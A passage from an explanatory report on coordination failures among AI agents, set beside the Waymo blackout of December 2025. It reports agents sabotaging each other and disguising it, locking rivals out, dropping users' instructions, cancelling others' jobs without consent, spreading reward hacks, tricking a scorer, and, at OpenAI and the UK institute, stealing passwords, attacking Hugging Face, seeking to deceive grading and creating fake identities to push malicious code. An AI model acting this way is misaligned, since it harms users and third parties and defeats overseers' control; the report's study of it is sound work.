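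Agents can also use up a resource they need later. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and others in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

The agents in the tests above did not answer to separate users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and compared this team with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and are releasing 74 as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. The table gives the average scores for two Claude models.

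| Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, which was part of the problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

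The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents act in ways the affected users would object to. The users in these experiments could not object, because each was only an opening message listing jobs, deadlines and consequences. A real researcher might have noticed an idle agent or a cancelled job and stepped in.

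In another setting, 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders and bookings, another agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its working text in only 47 to 67 per cent. Agents that had it in their working text followed the request in 56 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for those that did not.

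Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with several changes. The table shows the share of these cases in which the team now honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and confirmation by their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

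Rerunning the failed cases rescued many orders, because outcomes vary from run to run. Software that made agents read their messages first added a further 28 percentage points or so for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Written house rules against ordering early and overriding others helped less. More than a quarter of the failed cases still failed even when agents had to read their messages, since an agent can read a message without acting on it.

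More communication did not always help. In the third setting, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and an agent must move a routine appointment to make room. The agents succeed for an urgent patient only if the clinic sees that patient in time and rebooks the person who lost the slot. For four of the five models, agents without a direct message channel did at least as well as agents with one. With Opus 5, agents succeeded for 81.0 per cent of patients without the channel and 69.5 per cent with it. Agents without the channel could still pass on information through shared patient notes, much as cars can get information by observing each other.

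Clearer instructions helped the clinic teams. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. The coordinator apparently worked without these instructions, so the comparison favours the team. Still, the improvement suggests that the original shortfall came more from how the agents understood their task than from having one agent per user.

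### Incompatible instructions

Two cars that want the same part of an intersection can take turns, but some conflicts between agents can't be resolved that way. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

All the models tested quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, in some cases disguising what they were doing. The runs then ended in one of four ways:

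- Force. One agent locked the others out of the machine.
- Passivity. All but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce. All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement. The conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or never ended. The figure for Mythos 5 makes its conduct look more peaceful than it was, because it presumably includes the runs in which an agent locked the others out and only later let them back in.

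In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which was sensible because only the users could decide which language they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents ended the conflict by accepting the result and dropping their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

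Agents that share a goal can also block each other. Hammond and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind them. A copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, chose each car's moves from a written description of the scene. The researchers trained one copy on American rules, which they took to require moving right, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 when neither copy had this training.

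Each trained copy could follow its own rule correctly and still leave no lane free. The comparison does not separate the effect of different rules from the effect of training itself. That would require a third test with two copies trained on the same rules. Hammond and colleagues caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect driving with complex sensors and continuous control. A more capable model might avoid the problem by announcing which way it will move, but only if it accounts for the possibility that the other car follows a different rule.

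### Deadlock when everyone acts at once

Computer scientists use the example of philosophers around a table to illustrate the kind of deadlock that can trap token-passing cars. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can pick up a second one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to language models in *DPBench*. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait.

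When five agents chose simultaneously without sending messages, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose at random deadlocked in 13.3 per cent of runs. Random choices help because they make agents less likely to all reach for the same side, while copies of one model with the same instructions tend to reason their way to the same move.

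Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini, the model that had done worst.

| Conditions | Runs with deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| No messages; agents told to consider what others will do | 5% |
| No messages; agents told to vary when they reach for a fork | 0% |
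| No messages; agents told which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10.0% |

After a single round of messages, the agents may know that their plans conflict but still fail to resolve the conflict. If all five agents announce that they will take the left fork, they may all switch to the right and deadlock again. Further rounds give them more chances to settle on different moves.

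The agents can follow a rule about which fork to take first without exchanging messages. Odd-numbered agents reach left first and even-numbered agents reach right first, so some neighbours reach for the same fork. Only one of them gets it, which leaves another fork free for somebody to complete a pair. The agents ate 0.73 meals per step with this rule, compared with 0.56 with three rounds of messages.

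Letting the agents act one at a time prevented deadlock for three of the five language models. But Claude Opus 4.5 failed to finish in 60 per cent of runs and Grok 4.1, from xAI, in 25 per cent. In the failed runs, Claude's agents chose to wait about 36 per cent of the time and held forks that others needed until the 30-step limit. Waiting while holding forks caused a liveness failure, although waiting is a safe default at a crossing.

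Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. Their results support the weaker claim that a model can do well with a good protocol even if it does badly without one. They varied the message and instruction settings only for Gemini. They ran each setting 20 times, so observing no deadlocks is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent.

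### Liars and lone witnesses

Anthropic tested whether agents could detect an unreliable source. One agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

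In a second test, which had the opposite danger, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and then voted. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but each knew only some of the facts that favoured the right one. For example, all four might know the same three points for candidate X, while each also knows a different point for candidate Y. Each agent then counts three points for X and one for Y, although the group together knows four points for Y.

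Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because their agents did not share their facts or did not give them enough weight.

Making agents more suspicious would help in the first test but do harm in the second. An agent that ignores any report the others do not support will discard the liar's reports, but also every point in favour of Y, because each comes from only one agent. An agent that believes every lone report will choose the right candidate, but will also follow the liar.

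To do well in both tests, an agent must consider why a report lacks support. The lying scout contradicts others who saw the same road, while the lone witness reports something the others could not have seen. Ahmad and colleagues use this distinction in their trust score for cars, which requires confirmation only from cars that should be able to see the suspect. But a liar would pass this check by inventing something that nobody else could have seen.

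Agents may also have good reasons to withhold facts. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which personal assistants arrange meetings with each other while deciding how much to reveal about the people they represent. An assistant that shares everything might find a better time but expose private information.

### Identical choices and higher prices

Copies of the same model often make the same choice even when many others are available. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch, a working copy of the code, the same name. When a group of agents could choose any impressive project, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated game where players gain by cooperating but can profit by betraying each other, all the agents began betraying each other at the same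 time and lost most of the gains from cooperating.

These are small examples of correlated failure. If one agent in a mixed group makes a bad decision, the others may compensate, but copies of one model are all likely to make the same bad decision. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Tests with identical copies may therefore exaggerate this problem. They may also understate other problems because, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, systems derived from the same model could predict each other more easily.

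Agents that reason alike can also keep prices high more easily. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods should undercut each other until almost no profit remains. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel read a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny.

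Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also observed sellers drifting into high prices without an explicit communication channel. Instructions to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed to prevent this when it was still profitable. In another test, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay to guarantee their place in the queue. Some repeatedly took the cheap places and left others with slow or unaffordable service. The equivalent at an intersection would be a few cars always going first, which breaks no safety rule.

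### How cheating spreads

A car that falsely claims to have stopped can gain priority at one crossing, but its lie doesn't change the fixed rules that the other cars follow. Language-model agents, by contrast, can read each other's work and change what they do in response. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way.

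Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent would fail the test or report the task, while a cheating agent would write code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the tests.

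Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 4 per cent cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat. Even in teams that started with an empty record, and so had no example to follow, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated with this sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

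Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. Telling agents, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized it cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. Agents may take an "accepted" label as a sign that cheating is allowed, and they can learn how to cheat from the code itself. They can still learn the method from the code when the cheat has been rejected.

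Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

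To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and placed one cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents sent warnings, the share stayed at 12 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

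It is less clear how long the effect lasts. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

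About 80 per cent of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

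### Leaders and the spread of errors

In an Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some received fixed roles, and some had a chief executive who handed out the work. The differences were small, and all the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace that no human player could follow. This is weak evidence against putting one agent in charge to improve coordination, because a good leader could not make much difference if none of the agents could judge what makes a game enjoyable.

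The leaders in Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget test had a clearer task. Each was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leaders alone had the tools to change jobs, while others could only give advice. Both kinds improved results at every team size. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the single coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

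The benefit seems to come from an agreed order of priority. In the fourth setting, four users wanted to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline, but there was not enough capacity to test every correction. Teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for the coordinator. With a leader, a stated priority order and an early decision to drop the last correction, both models reached 97 per cent. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone. A leader made almost no difference to the food orders and bookings, where the usual fault was an unread message.

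A neutral member that cannot decide anything may also be of little use. Huang and colleagues found that agents with different constraints could fail to agree when a mediator only summarized their positions. But giving one agent authority creates another risk, because agents in their tests abandoned plans that met the required standards once an agent with apparent authority preferred something else. Majorities had a similar effect, even when the moderator initially opposed the majority view.

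An agent that judges other agents can also be manipulated. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on texts that mentioned this weakness, then asked it to write film reviews for a high score. When told that another language model would score them, it tricked the scorer in about 4 per cent of cases and received 1,000 points on a ten-point scale. It never tried this when told that a human would score them.

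Central checking can catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. Groups whose members worked separately and then combined their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a central agent that checked the work.

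These figures describe errors in the record of the agents' work, not wrong final answers. They cannot be multiples of the rate of wrong answers, because a single agent's rate of 10 per cent would become 172 per cent for a group. The separate agents did not exchange messages, so their figure reflects a lack of checking more than the spread of errors between agents.

The best structure depended on the task. Groups with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Groups whose agents talked directly to each other did 9.2 per cent better at searching the web. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent could already solve more than 45 per cent of the tasks.

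Some work needs little coordination. In a search for security flaws, for example, an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 programs for such flaws and share what they found on a forum. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Much of the difference arose because the group could search more widely. In the parts of the programs that both searched, they were about equally efficient.

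Where agents do build on each other's work, an error may grow or shrink at each step. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured this by running the same task with and without an error in an agent's input. They estimated how strongly each agent passes errors on, and combined the estimates along the route that the messages take. In a simplified version with one kind of error, the rule for each agent is

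error in output = response of the agent × error in input

Suppose three agents work in a chain and each passes on 60 per cent of an error. About 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of an error that enters at the first agent reaches the final answer, compared with 60 per cent of one that enters at the last. The structure is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot predict from it alone how much damage an error will do.

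The full method tracks several kinds of error, and Yu and colleagues tested it on six structures, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies. Its predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual steps. Adding retrieved evidence at the agent the method identified as weakest improved accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. However, the method does not allow negative responses, so it cannot represent errors that cancel each other out.

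By the same reasoning, a central agent can reduce errors that come from its workers but spread its own errors to all of them. Comparisons of centralized and decentralized groups therefore need to vary where the error starts.

### Differences between model generations

Results can change substantially within a few months. In Anthropic's game-building test, groups of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files. Counting conflicts alone would have made the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups look successful, just as counting collisions alone would make an intersection look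 safe if no car ever entered it.

Newer models still fail in some ways. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 lost about half or more of the coordinator's score when working as teams on the computing budget. In the dispute over programming languages, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A failure rate measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate for its successor, and the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are useful mainly for showing how a failure can happen.

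The runs were also short, which gave the agents little time to build reputations or learn whom to trust. They had four hours for the programming dispute, 12 for the game and at most 30 steps for the forks. Longer tests take a lot of compute. Running each of the 74 MAMUBench scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, according to Paliskara and colleagues.

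## Failures observed in robotaxi fleets and deployed AI agents

Robotaxis drive among people every day, including days when city infrastructure fails. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On 20 December, a power failure hit nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

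Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. When the software has low confidence, the car may also send a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it should go, and it waits for the answer. The assistant gives advice but does not steer the car.

### The San Francisco blackout

The table combines the account of the day that Waymo (2026) gave its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), with the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments.

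| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power failure and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
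| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and recalls cars faster |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

In its filing, Waymo describes no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. The car near the substation may have stopped for some other reason.

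Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Some of the stops were caused by traffic jams or other stationary vehicles rather than dark signals.

Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The four-way-stop rule therefore worked many times. But the figure counts completed crossings, so it could include cars that waited a long time before going.

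The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late.

Waymo's human-staffed hotline, which police, firefighters and other first responders call when they need a car moved, also became overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were answering about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

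The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### A fallback sized for separate problems

At the dark signals, each Waymo car applied the four-way-stop rule by itself and, if unsure, sent a question to a person. The system failed because too many cars asked at once. The cars did not negotiate with one another, so no coordination protocol between them broke down. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

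Suppose, for example, that each of the 829 cars independently needs help 1 per cent of the time. On average, about eight cars would need help at any moment, and more than 20 almost never would, so 20 assistants would be plenty. If a blackout raised the share to 10 per cent, about 83 cars would need help at once, and the 20 assistants could serve fewer than a quarter of them.

The percentages are invented, because Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or assistants on duty. But the company's explanation fits this pattern. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. After the blackout, it began to adjust them to the size of its fleet.

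KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That could be more than enough operators on an ordinary day but far too few when a whole district loses its traffic signals. Waymo told the city that it forecasts demand for assistance and can increase the supply, but a forecast based on ordinary days would not have predicted the demand during this outage.

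Waiting for confirmation is a safe default for a single car, and neither filing reports a collision at a dark signal. But when hundreds of cars wait, they occupy lanes that ambulances, buses and other robotaxis need, so a rule that is safe at one crossing causes a liveness failure across a district.

Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If three robotaxis are queuing at a dark signal and an assistant answers the third one first, that car can't use the answer because the other two are blocking it. Dresner and Stone's intersection manager had the same problem when cars at the back of a queue took reservations that the front car needed.

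Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suggested that poor handling of a queue of requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritizing problems.

Waymo's filing attributes the stalls to slow answers from the cars' assistants, and the city's filing doesn't mention lost connections as a cause. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and several experts told reporters early on that the cars might have lost contact with their assistants, but the blackout is not a documented case of cars stalling for that reason. Lost service would be harder to fix than slow answers, because extra assistants can't help a car that can't reach them.

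By the end of January 2026, Waymo had changed its software in two ways. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and lets one decision replace hundreds of separate requests. This also creates a new shared source of error, since a region marked by mistake would affect every car in it, although each car would still have its own sensors.

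### The response in 2026 and the gridlock of 4 July

Waymo did not release its figures on stalled robotaxis at first. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative told a CPUC conference on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the number of stops but argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules.

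The city disagreed and wanted the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, joint exercises with city departments, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, but the city had documented at least four such incidents and thought the true number was higher. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, went further and argued that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

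At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologized for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. A state law, AB 1777, was already set to impose a hotline standard in July 2026, requiring that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The requirement does not limit how long a car can wait for help.

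Three days after that deadline, robotaxis stalled in San Francisco again. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours.

The crowds probably caused much of this jam, and the report doesn't show how much the robotaxis added to it. But the batteries are another example of a shared cause. A company can easily tow one car with a flat battery, but a long jam drains the batteries of many cars in the same place and holds up the tow trucks too.

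Six weeks later, CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and its expansion to more of Northern and Southern California.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In the same month as the fireworks jam, AI agents in a test at OpenAI caused harm by communicating when their developer had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

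Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days.

The agents worked in separate environments but installed software from the same internal server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message on this server asking others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

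*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected such a check, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the program.

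The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of this search. On 10 July, an agent found working passwords for the platform and posted them on the board. The next day, agents gained deeper access to its systems, and about 700 eventually took part. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were looking for information about the scoring program or access to it. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

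Agents had already used the same server as a message board in June. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. New agents were communicating through the server again by 8 July. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that OpenAI had cleared the earlier board without detecting it.

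### Rules that the agents made up

The agents soon developed their own coordination protocol. Some assigned tasks, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could claim ownership of a shared file, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan.

These rules sometimes worked. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. Another agent waited, announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the plan, restored the file from its own copy. When the owner returned, it accepted the change. The takeover could have gone badly if the owner had been restoring a different version at the same time.

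In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Unlike the reservation protocol, which treats silence as a refusal, the agent treated it as consent, even though the others might not have read the message in time. Agents also ignored each other's requests to wait. One found that someone had changed its files while its HOLD request was in force.

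Anybody could also post under any name. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages, but found one agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

The protocol included almost no role for people. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed passwords, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Some took their concerns to the board instead, so the agents involved in the misconduct also judged it.

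Members of the board occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the attack continued.

### Why the attack spread

METR attributes the behaviour partly to the test. Impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat, the shared server let them find each other, and long running times let them organise large projects. Agents also noted that others were already taking part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

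Training may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to carry out work for a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to each other. METR did not investigate this question.

It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Agents copied accepted cheats at a similar rate in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat. As Anderson points out, OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board, and those may have been the ones most likely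 to join an attack.

Some agents risked failing their own task to test an idea for the others, which is hard to explain if each was only after its own score. However, many of these agents had little time left or expected to be disqualified anyway, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

### Messages between test runs at the UK institute

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents also acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

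In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

The coordination was simpler than at OpenAI. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The institute had kept the runs apart on its own computers, but all of them could reach GitHub.

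The institute gives several reasons for the agents' conduct. The agents pursued a hard task persistently, had open access to the internet, and had no specific instruction not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. That mistake can't fully explain the conduct, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. The institute doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

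### Too little coordination and too much

The blackout and the OpenAI incident both began as correlated failures, in which many cars had trouble with dark traffic signals at once and many agents got stuck on impossible tasks at once.

The two cases then differed in the effect of sharing information. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars sent separate questions about largely the same problem, and one piece of shared information could have answered many of them. At OpenAI, sharing information caused the damage, because hundreds of other agents could quickly use what one had discovered. Human involvement also differed, since Waymo's human assistants received more requests than they could answer, while OpenAI's agents did not ask anyone.

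Stopping also had different effects, because a stopped car still blocks the road while an AI agent that stops running obstructs nothing. Reports in San Francisco peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service. When a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, activity on the board fell sharply. But the passwords they had stolen and the files they had altered could still have been useful to others, as the accounts left on GitHub were.

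### What the incident reports leave out

It is hard to calculate a failure rate from any of these events. Waymo counted 1,593 long stops on the day of the blackout but did not publish the number for an ordinary Saturday, and it treats its regular data on stops as confidential. The city's comparison of 42 incidents with six depends on people reporting them, and people may report more readily when stalled robotaxis are in the news. Nobody publishes a report when a blackout passes without trouble.

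KQED and SFCTA both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is roughly the number of stops. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area.

The UK institute did publish its totals. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). Even this rate isn't reliable, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

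The companies also control much of the evidence. Waymo wrote the only detailed account of its requests for assistance. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

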